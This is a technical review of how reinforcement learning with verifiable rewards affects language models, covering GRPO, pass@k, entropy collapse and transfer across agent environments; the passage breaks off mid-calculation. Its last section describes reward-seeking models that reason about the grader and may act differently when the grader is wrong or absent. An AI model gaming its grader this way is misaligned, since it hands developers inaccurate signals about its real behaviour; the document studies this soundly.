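Reward shaping is useful when an agent almost never succeeds by chance. A language model has already learned a lot from text, so it sometimes solves hard problems without shaping, and engineers can reward it for the final result alone. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), they give the model a maths or programming problem, and it writes out its reasoning and an answer. A program then checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. RLVR has made models much better at maths and programming, but some researchers argue that it also leaves them with fewer ways of solving problems, and even reduces the number of problems they can solve.

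Most of the experiments on this question use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Instead of training a critic as PPO does, GRPO has the model answer the same problem several times and uses the group's average reward as its estimate of how well an attempt should turn out. If r₁ to r_G are the rewards of the G answers, the advantage of answer i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

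Suppose six of eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Every token (word fragment) in an answer gets the same advantage, including any mistaken steps in an answer that came out right. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often needs many answers per problem, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others. If all eight answers are wrong or all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

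### How the likelier solution pulls ahead

Suppose a model solves a problem by one correct strategy with probability 0.5, by another with probability 0.1, and gets it wrong with probability 0.4. The average reward is 0.6, so both correct strategies have an advantage of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. As in the forked corridor, the expected update to a strategy's logit (its preference score) is the learning rate times the strategy's probability times its advantage. This is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 times the learning rate for the first strategy and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 times the learning rate for the second. The first strategy's logit therefore rises five times as fast, although the two are equally reliable. GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which roughly doubles both updates and leaves their ratio unchanged.

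If training follows these average updates in small steps until the model is right 99% of the time, the first strategy ends up with a probability of 96% and the second with 3%. The research group Geodesic proves that in a simple model of this kind, when two options are tied for best, the one that starts out more likely keeps increasing its lead. If both strategies begin equally likely, chance in the first few samples can decide which one takes over. When a strategy has a probability of 10%, a group of eight answers will not include it 43% of the time.

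Geodesic warns that this toy model doesn't prove that language models behave the same way. A real model has no separate logit for each strategy, and training on one solution can raise the probability of others that share some of its steps.

### One attempt or many

Researchers measure how much a model can still solve with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer to a problem is right with probability p, then

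$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems.

Suppose a base model, the model before RLVR, has a 2% chance of answering each problem correctly on each try. It would score 2% at k = 1 and 99.4% at k = 256. If RLVR raised that chance to 90% on four fifths of the problems and reduced it to zero on the rest, the trained model would score 72% at k = 1 and 80% at k = 256. The base model would score higher from k = 80 onwards. The trained model would therefore be far better for someone who wants a single answer, and the base model would be better only for someone who can collect at least 80 answers to each problem and recognise a correct one.

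Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared real models in this way. For mathematics they mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, each before and after GRPO. The six benchmarks ranged from school word problems to the AIME, an American competition, and each model gave up to 1,024 answers per problem. They also tested models on programming and on maths problems with images.

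The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models caught up and overtook them on every benchmark, typically when k reached the tens or hundreds. On a benchmark called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition-level problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

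| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | New problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps more than doubled pass@1 on new problems and barely lowered pass@256. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on new problems by only 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4, while pass@1 on the training problems kept climbing. Much of the narrowing in this run therefore came from training long after the model had stopped learning much that carried over to new problems.

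The trained models also solved few problems that the base models couldn't. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 programming problems, another trained model solved one that its base model hadn't and failed to solve four that its base model had. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, adds no fundamentally new reasoning, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve. They also found that a base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, raised pass@k at both small and large k.

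### Reasoning or lucky guesses

A model that gets 1,024 attempts might reach some right answers by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23% of problems with 256 attempts and 64% with 1,024. The base model's lead with many attempts could therefore just mean that it guesses more widely.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model's correct answers came from luck. They removed the AIME problems that it occasionally answered correctly without writing any reasoning. On the 18 that remained, the base model still overtook the trained one. They then read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. Among these AIME problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. On the school word problems, the figures were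 24 of 25 and 23 of 25. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

These samples are small, but they suggest that most of the base models' success at large k involved real reasoning. That reasoning sometimes contained mistakes. In one published example, the base model calculated that a negative number of residents owned all four items on a list, noticed that this was impossible, and made further mistakes before reaching the right answer from a valid equation.

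### Which losses are real

Apparent crossings between two pass@k curves can also come from noise or from how the test is run. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) required clear evidence that the trained model was ahead at some k and behind at a larger one. Yang tested nine public trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on, with commonly used limits on answer length. Only one model met the standard, narrowly, and it no longer did after a correction for the number of tests. The others may still have fallen behind at larger k by an amount too small for these tests to detect.

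The length limits mattered because base models tend to write longer answers, and an answer that runs out of space counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 31% of its answers, and its trained version in 12%. The curves for that pair didn't cross at 8,000 tokens, crossed inconclusively at 16,000 and crossed clearly at 32,000, so the tighter limits had hidden a real loss.

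Yang then gave four trained models 1,060 other competition problems with the longer limit. The two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model at some k between 11 and 63, while the two with 7 billion showed no detectable loss up to k = 128. In a controlled experiment with another 1.5-billion-parameter model, all four GRPO versions fell behind the base model near k = 200 and stayed behind up to k = 4,096. A version trained to imitate written solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

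The losses came from a small number of problems. For example, a base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. Most hard problems became easier, but on 2–3% of the problems that the base model could solve, the trained model had settled on one wrong answer. Even when Yang gave it up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, it usually still failed to solve the problem. Training directly on these problems would have penalised the wrong answer, so the model probably learned the mistake from other problems where similar reasoning had worked.

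Pass@k is very sensitive to such splits. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems per attempt, and training raises one chance to 2% and lowers the other to zero. The average stays at 1%, but pass@256 across the two problems falls from 92% to 50%.

### Falling entropy

RLVR also usually causes a steep fall in entropy. In a GRPO run described in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply in the first 50 steps and soon approached zero. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

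Cui and colleagues could describe the relation between accuracy R and entropy H with a simple curve:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. The curve implies a ceiling of b − a, which the model reaches when its entropy is zero. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about 1 percentage point.

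This fit doesn't prove that the loss of entropy stops the improvement. Accuracy rises and entropy falls during the same period, so a smooth curve could link them even if neither caused the other. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some researchers have improved performance by deliberately reducing entropy. Cui and colleagues also note that studies with other models or training data found different patterns. They think the ceiling comes from the loss of entropy rather than from an intrinsic limit of reinforcement learning.

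The cause of the fall itself is better understood. For a small update with learning rate η, in a model with a separate logit for each option, *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives the change in entropy as

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl(\log \pi(a),\;\pi(a)A(a)\bigr).$$

When the more likely options also tend to receive the larger updates, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. In the example with two correct strategies, entropy starts at 0.943 and the first update lowers it by 0.017 times the learning rate. If only the strategy with a probability of 0.1 were correct, the first update would raise entropy by 0.019 times the learning rate. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, presumably because a pretrained model's most likely choices are usually good.

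### Keeping entropy up

The simplest remedy is to reward entropy directly, but too strong a bonus can outweigh the reward for right answers. GRPO normally stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by 20% in a round of updates. *Clip-higher* raises this limit to 28%, which mostly preserves updates that increase entropy. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a limited entropy term to the advantage, after finding that words such as "however" and self-checking tend to occur where entropy is high.

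Cui and colleagues proposed two more targeted methods. *Clip-Cov* skips the update for a few randomly chosen tokens with high covariance, and *KL-Cov* penalises large changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. In results published in the *Recipe* (2025) of the training library verl, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 40.6% accuracy over seven maths benchmarks with KL-Cov, compared with 38.6% with GRPO. A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 52.2% with KL-Cov, compared with 45.8% with GRPO. Clip-Cov did almost as well as KL-Cov.

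These methods don't always prevent collapse. According to *What Broke & Why*, Clip-Cov slowed the loss of entropy, but one run did well early on and then collapsed into short answers. In another run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed high while accuracy rose and fell repeatedly, so high entropy alone wasn't enough for steady learning.

Lower entropy also explains only part of the drop in pass@k at large k. Yue and colleagues made a trained model's sampling more random until its output entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

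### Lost errors and lost solutions

The usual entropy figure is an average over the tokens of both right and wrong answers. If a fraction p of a model's answers are right, this average is

$$H = p\,H_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,H_{\text{wrong}}.$$

Yu, Li and Wu (2026) argue in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* that a drop in average token entropy doesn't show whether a model is making fewer errors or has lost correct solutions. Suppose right answers have an average entropy of 0.2 and wrong ones 0.4. If accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, the overall average falls from 0.30 to 0.22, even if the model keeps every correct solution it had. Even the entropy of right answers alone can fall just because the model words the same solution in fewer ways.

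Yu and colleagues trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters by six methods, including GRPO, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. Wrong answers had higher entropy than right answers to the same questions in all 12 trained models, and clearly higher in 10. Accuracy did not follow entropy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, but its models solved 61% and 71% of the problems in a maths benchmark on one attempt, up from 49% and 36% before training.

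To measure lost solutions directly, Yu and colleagues grouped valid answers by strategy and calculated the entropy of the strategies' shares. The exponential of this entropy is the effective number of strategies, which equals 2 if a model uses two equally often. In the earlier two-strategy example, this number falls from 1.57 to 1.14 by the time the model reaches 99% accuracy, so the model keeps 73% of its original variety.

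The real models kept more, retaining between 84% and almost 100% of their effective number of correct strategies, depending on the method. The methods that retained more also tended to have a higher pass@64, and GTPO had the lowest figures for both at each model size. This link is tentative because it rests on only five or six methods at each size, with one training run per method. It still supports the idea that models do worse over many attempts because they lose correct strategies, while a fall in average entropy can be harmless.

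### Can training extend what a model can solve?

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models training as shifting probability among a fixed set of strategies that many problems share. It proves that in this model, with one exception, any update that raises pass@1 lowers pass@k below the base model's for some k. This is because probabilities must add up to 1, so making some strategies more likely makes others less likely. The proof assumes that the set of strategies is fixed, but real training might introduce strategies that the base model practically never used.

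Even ordinary RLVR makes some new problems solvable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but as training continued the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the overall score did not reflect the gains. Updating the model only on problems from the group with the lowest success rate raised pass@256 above the base model's. Updating it on problems it already solved more often could lower pass@256.

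GRPO has trouble with the hardest problems because it can't learn from a group of answers that all fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a teacher to address this. In each of three rounds, they gave the model up to 256 attempts at each training problem and picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what it could solve. They trained the model on worked solutions to these problems, then used GRPO to train it on problems of suitable difficulty.

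Across five models, the new method raised average pass@256 on three maths benchmarks by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Cai and colleagues count 538 cases in which a base model failed a problem in all 256 attempts, and the new method made 226 of them solvable. The averages are more reliable than these counts, because 86 of the 538 cases are attributed to one model whose published scores imply only about 53.

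These results show that a training process that includes RLVR can extend the range of problems a model can solve within 256 attempts, but not that reward alone can do so. The teacher supplied solutions, and the main comparison had no model that received those solutions without the reinforcement training. Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model extends this range.

All these experiments used small open models, with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't establish what the frontier systems of late 2026 can't do. Those systems have proved new theorems, but that doesn't show where the ability came from. To find out, researchers would have to give the same system's base model a very large number of attempts at the same problem.

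The reward doesn't make narrowing inevitable either. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies, which learn from the same kind of reward. An evolution strategy makes many copies of the model with small random changes to their parameters, scores the copies on problems, and moves the original towards the changes that scored well. Ba and colleagues gave both methods a similar amount of computing. They trained the first three models in the table on school word problems and tested them on six varied tasks. They trained the last on harder maths and tested it on four maths benchmarks.

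| Model | Pass@1: base | Pass@1: GRPO | Pass@1: evolution | Pass@32: base | Pass@32: GRPO | Pass@32: evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

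GRPO gave the best single-attempt scores, and evolution strategies gave the best scores over 32 attempts. GRPO scored below the base model at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of the 18 comparisons on the varied tasks. The average differences are mostly small, and these tests used far fewer attempts than the number at which Yang's controlled GRPO runs fell behind.

Training with evolution strategies and then GRPO sometimes combined the advantages of both. On the harder maths, this order scored 52.3% with one attempt (k = 1), close to GRPO's best, and 79.2% with 32 attempts, better than either method alone. With the Llama model, it scored 76.5% with 32 attempts, slightly worse than GRPO alone.

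## Language models moved to tasks they were not trained on

A language model can lose some of its ways of solving maths problems and still be very good at maths. But people also use these models for work that their reinforcement training never covered, where they sometimes fail in strange ways. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described one such failure in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. A programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and the fix introduces a second bug. When the programmer points this out, the model brings back the first one. Sutskever found this hard to reconcile with models' high scores on difficult tests.

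Sutskever suggested two explanations. The first, which he called the more whimsical, is that reinforcement training makes models too single-minded. The second is that developers have to choose which tasks to train on, and may inadvertently choose ones that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for only 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career.

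If training has made a model single-minded, it should do worse on unfamiliar tasks than it did before training. If developers are only training for the tests, the model should improve on the tests and stay about the same elsewhere. Sutskever offered no measurements, so choosing between these two explanations requires testing the same model, before and after training, on tasks unlike the ones it practised.

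### Reinforcement training compared with imitation

Two papers from earlier in 2025 seem to count against the idea of single-mindedness. Both compared reinforcement training with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate written answers. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, by Chu and colleagues, concludes that reinforcement training generalizes while supervised fine-tuning memorizes. Huan and colleagues tested models on tasks that take a single reply and found that reinforcement training preserved more ability on kinds of task the models were not trained on. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, cite both papers as evidence that reinforcement training transfers more robustly.

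A likely reason is that reinforcement training makes some of the model's own answers more probable, whereas imitation can push the model towards wording and methods it would almost never have used, which probably changes the network more.

This finding is compatible with Sutskever's first explanation because it compares reinforcement training with supervised fine-tuning, not with the model before either kind of training. Suppose a model scores 50 on an unfamiliar task. After supervised fine-tuning on something else it scores 40, and after reinforcement training on the same material it scores 47. In that case, reinforcement training transfers better than supervised fine-tuning but still lowers the model's original score.

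### Training in one environment and testing in others

Xi and colleagues made the before-and-after comparison with agents, which act over many steps instead of giving one answer. They used five simulated text environments. In WebShop, the agent finds and buys a product that matches a request, and in SearchQA, it answers questions with a search engine. In TextCraft, it makes items from the game Minecraft, in ALFWorld, it does household chores, and in BabyAI, it finds objects in a grid of rooms. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO and averaged each final score over eight attempts per task.

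Training transferred well from easy to hard tasks within one environment. Xi and colleagues divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones by how often the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded before training. Training that model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Training on the hard tasks raised it to 81.4, so training on easy tasks produced 94% of the gain from training on hard ones. In SearchQA, the figure was only 64%. Much of the early improvement in WebShop probably came from learning how to use the shop, which every task there requires, while a hard SearchQA question may depend on facts that don't come up in easy ones.

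Transfer between environments was much weaker. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's scores after training in one environment at a time:

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
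| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training on ALFWorld raised the agent's score there by 65.4 points and its scores in the other four environments by an average of 3.1 points. Across all five training runs, the average gain was 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 points elsewhere. An agent moved to an unfamiliar environment therefore got, on average, about 8% of the improvement that training there would have given it. The average gain elsewhere is positive, which fits Sutskever's second explanation better than his first. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the test sets contain between 90 and 400 tasks and the published scores don't include any measure of variation across repeated training runs.

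The clearest transfer came from training on SearchQA, which raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. In an example that Xi and colleagues analyse, the untrained model pasted the shopper's whole request into the search bar, while the model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details. But training on WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only 2 points.

The worst result was in WebShop, where the score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training on BabyAI. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on this list and struggled to choose valid actions without it. That would be a shortcut like those of the maze and Atari agents, but it can't be the whole explanation. ALFWorld and TextCraft don't list the valid actions either, and the agent did slightly better in both after training on BabyAI. The 3-billion-parameter model also improved at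 WebShop after the same training, from 15.3 to 28.4, although its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5.

Some failures resembled that of Ghosh's image-guessing agent, which repeated its first wrong guess. Given a SearchQA question, an agent trained on ALFWorld kept repeating nearly the same search, while one trained on SearchQA made its queries more specific until it found the answer. This is one example chosen for illustration, and the model might have got stuck in the same way before reinforcement training.

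### Several environments in turn

Xi and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter model in one environment and then a second, for all 20 ordered pairs. They report that it kept its old skills and learned the new environment as well as, or better than, a model trained only there. The first claim is mostly right. The score in the first environment fell by an average of 2.0 points during the second stage. The biggest fall was in TextCraft, from 80.9 to 71.6 after training on SearchQA.

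The second part overstates the published scores. Models trained on two environments in sequence outscored models trained only on the second in just 5 of the 20 pairs, and scored 2.3 points lower on average. Most of the differences were small. In the worst case, a model trained first on ALFWorld scored 75.6 on BabyAI, compared with 88.8 for a model trained only on BabyAI. This is negative transfer, though much milder than the complete failures of Ahn and colleagues' robot arm. The scores alone can't show whether the cause was lost plasticity, poor exploration or chance.

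The order of training also affected scores in environments the model had not trained on. A model trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 on TextCraft, compared with 25.0 for the reverse order. Training on BabyAI after TextCraft lowered the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0. But a model that had already trained on WebShop still scored 86.4 there after BabyAI, so BabyAI mainly reduced WebShop performance in models that had not trained on WebShop.

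Training on all five environments in turn gave results comparable to training on a random mixture of them, with more forgetting in ALFWorld and SearchQA. One model can evidently learn all five. This doesn't show that a varied mixture improves transfer, because none of the five is unfamiliar to a model that has trained on them all.

### Which training does the least damage

In Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, training in one environment usually made a model worse in the others. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on WebShop, ALFWorld, a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban, or SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. They repeated each run three times. The model couldn't do SciWorld at all at first, so they gave it supervised training on expert demonstrations, along with its own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. The table gives the percentage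 of tasks this model then solved before and after reinforcement training:

| Trained on | Gain on that task | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement training | – | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | – | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | 17.0 | – | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | 20.0 | 34.0 | – | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | +20.2 | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | – |

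All 12 scores on other tasks fell, as single-mindedness would predict. In Xi and colleagues' study, by contrast, training on ALFWorld raised the WebShop score. The two studies used different models, and Liu and colleagues' model had already had some supervised training in three of the four environments, so it may have lost skills it had recently learned there. That can't explain the fall in Sokoban, which the supervised training didn't include.

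Training on SciWorld lowered scores in the other environments the least, by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 3.7 for Sokoban, 4.7 for WebShop and 6.7 for ALFWorld. This was partly because the model learned less from SciWorld, where its score rose by only 20 points. But the amount learned is not the only factor. When Liu and colleagues trained on Sokoban for twice as long, the gain there rose to more than 65 points, above ALFWorld's, yet the average loss elsewhere was still only 4.7 points, below ALFWorld's 6.7.

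Realism didn't matter much. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, left the model better at laboratory tasks than training on ALFWorld, a simulated home. Liu and colleagues propose two other factors. One is how much information the agent must read at each step, measured by text length. The other is how much planning a task takes, measured by the average number of steps, with failures counted as 50. Sokoban scores high on both, while ALFWorld has by far the shortest text. But with only four environments, many other properties would fit the ranking equally well. The planning measure also rises whenever the model fails more often, whatever the reason.

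Liu and colleagues tested the first factor directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the text in half of the training attempts. The actions and rewards stayed the same. Success on other tasks rose in 11 of 15 comparisons, fell in 3 and stayed the same in 1. For example, the model solved 25.8% of ALFWorld tasks after training on WebShop with the added details, and 17.0% after training without them. Performance on the training task changed by no more than 4 points.

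These results are good evidence that the added details help, but not that longer text is the reason. The details also varied between attempts, so the agent had more practice at ignoring irrelevant details, much as CoinRun agents benefited from more varied levels. Adding the same irrelevant paragraph to every attempt would separate the effect of length from the effect of variety.

### Thinking aloud and earlier imitation

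Letting the model write out its reasoning before each action sometimes made a larger difference. After training on ALFWorld, the model solved 30.5% of WebShop tasks with written reasoning and 1.0% without it. When trained on Sokoban, the model improved more on Sokoban itself without reasoning, by 60.7 points instead of 35.7, but it then did worse in all three other environments. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model acting without reasoning can learn patterns that work only in its training environment.

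Reasoning didn't always help. After training on WebShop, the model scored 12.5% on Sokoban without reasoning and 9.0% with it. Liu and colleagues also switched reasoning off in the tests and compared both versions with the same starting scores. Without reasoning, the model may have been worse at WebShop before it trained on ALFWorld, so part of the gap could come from how it answered in the test rather than from what it had learned.

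Earlier supervised training helped preserve performance on the tasks it covered. Liu and colleagues compared the model in the table with one that had only 20 steps of reinforcement training on WebShop. When they trained both on Sokoban, WebShop success fell from 38.3% to 34.0% for the model with supervised training and from 34.4% to 15.0% for the one without it. The supervised training data for WebShop came from the model's own attempts, including failures, so the benefit didn't depend on perfect examples.

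Supervised training that left out Sokoban made the model's performance on it more vulnerable to later reinforcement training on another task. After reinforcement training on WebShop, the model with earlier supervised training fell from solving 14.1% of Sokoban puzzles to 9.0%, while the model without it still solved 12.8%, about the same as before. The two kinds of training can therefore interact, so studies that compare one with the other may miss effects that appear when developers use both.

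### From maths to medicine and law

To study transfer between kinds of reasoning, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 publicly available models with their versions from before reinforcement training. They used 16 tests of maths, programming, and knowledge-heavy subjects such as medicine and law. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

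Individual models varied widely around these averages. One programming model with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points in programming and lost 23 elsewhere. A 14-billion-parameter model trained by the same method gained about 25 points in programming and 24 elsewhere. Eight of the 18 models got worse in the subjects they had trained on.

Some of the changes may have little to do with reasoning. A finance model's accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, fell from 3.26% to 1.28%. The possible answers are yes, no and maybe, so random guessing would score about 33%. The model probably failed to give most of its answers in the expected form, both before and after training.

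Hu and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment, in which they trained separate copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems in maths, programming or knowledge-heavy reasoning. The maths copy gained 3.13 points in maths and lost 1.81 elsewhere. The second figure combines an improvement in programming with a larger loss in the knowledge-heavy subjects. The programming copy also got worse at those subjects.

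The copy trained on knowledge-heavy problems improved at maths but did worse in its own category. That category includes medicine, law and finance, which have less in common than arithmetic and algebra, so its tasks may not be very similar. When Hu and colleagues repeated the maths training with a Llama model, it gained 6.47 points in maths and 1.41 elsewhere, so the loss depended on which model they started from. They attribute the weak transfer to reinforcement training itself, but they didn't train any copies by imitation on the same problems, so other training might have transferred as badly or worse.

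Neither of Sutskever's explanations fits all these results. Training on one kind of task helps most with similar tasks, and its effect on other tasks ranges from a modest gain to a serious loss, depending on the model and the tasks. The experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most of these models had trained on only one or two kinds of task. But Sutskever was talking about commercial models whose developers keep adding new training environments.

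### Training that changes which policy a model uses

A model that gets worse at a task may have lost the ability or stopped using it. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built models in which they could produce the second kind of failure.

The experimenters started with a small language model and simple multiple-choice science questions, each labelled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The label had no bearing on the answer. They used supervised training to teach the model two policies, called Alice and Bob. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. Each response begins with the policy's name, so the experimenters could see which one the model was using. After this training, the model used each policy about half the time.

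The researchers then applied reinforcement training to questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%. On the same questions labelled B, accuracy fell from 40% to zero, because the model now almost always responded as Alice, who refuses questions labelled B. Training on questions labelled B instead had the opposite effect.

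Barzdukas and colleagues explain this with a model of the mixture,

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x),$$

where x is the question, y the response, πᵢ one of the policies and wᵢ its share. They assume that training changes the shares but not the policies themselves. Each share depends on a preference score ηᵢ, as with the maths strategies in the last section, and the average update is

$$\Delta\eta_i \propto w_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

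Here rᵢ is policy i's average reward on the training questions and r̄ is the average over the mixture. Suppose each policy is right 60% of the time on the questions it answers. On questions labelled A, Alice earns 0.6 and Bob earns 0, so with equal shares the average is 0.3. Alice's score then rises in proportion to 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and Bob's falls by the same amount. Bob's ability to answer questions labelled B makes no difference, because training contains none of them. As Alice's share approaches 1, the mixture's accuracy approaches 60% on A and zero on B.

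This predicts that accuracy on A will double, from 30% to 60%. It did in a preliminary test in which the experimenters sampled the model's answers at random. In the main results, accuracy started at 40% because the model always gave its most probable answer, which exaggerates any small preference for one name.

A larger version used six labels and 20 policies, each of which answered questions with three of the labels and refused the rest. After training on labels A, D and F, the model was about 60% accurate on those and scored zero on B, C and E. Training on three kinds of question instead of one didn't lead the model to answer the others, because the mixture contained no policy that answered all six. Such a policy would have earned the same reward as the one that answers only A, D and F. As with the two maths strategies, a tie helps whichever policy starts with the larger share, so training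 would not necessarily have favoured the more general one.

A third experiment shows such a tie. Questions were labelled with years from 2024 to 2027, and the supervised training data contained three policies, which answered questions up to 2024 (80% of the data), 2025 (15%) or 2026 (5%) and refused later ones. Barzdukas and colleagues then trained the model on questions labelled 2025. The 2025 and 2026 policies both answer these correctly, but the model used the 2025 policy in 81% of cases, probably because it had started with three times the share. Further training on questions labelled 2026 made the model switch to the 2026 policy. Its accuracy on questions labelled 2027 was zero at every stage.

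These models failed because the experimenters had taught them to refuse. The basic result also held in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and with two different sets of questions in place of the labels. Barzdukas and colleagues don't expect natural failures to look much like this. Their experiments show that training can make performance on an untested task collapse even when the task is identical, but not how often this happens or why training on BabyAI hurt WebShop performance. A further stage of WebShop training raised the WebShop score to 83.6, so the model could still learn the task. That doesn't show that it already had the skill and wasn't using it.

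### Varied training and the pursuit of reward

The obvious remedy for narrow training is to train on more kinds of task, which should favour strategies that work in many environments over those that work in only one. But one strategy that generalises this way is to work out what scores well with the grader, the program or model that assigns the reward. A model that does this is *reward-seeking*. It may behave as its developers want in training but differently when the grader is wrong or absent.

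*Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, uses a mathematical toy model to ask when training should produce such behaviour. It divides attempts into those in which the model reasons about the grader and those in which it uses skills specific to the task. Suppose the model reasons about the grader with probability p = 0.01 and succeeds 60% of the time when it does, compared with 40% when it doesn't. The ordinary policy-gradient update to its preference for such reasoning is then proportional to

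$$p(1-p)(0.6-0.4)=0.002.$$

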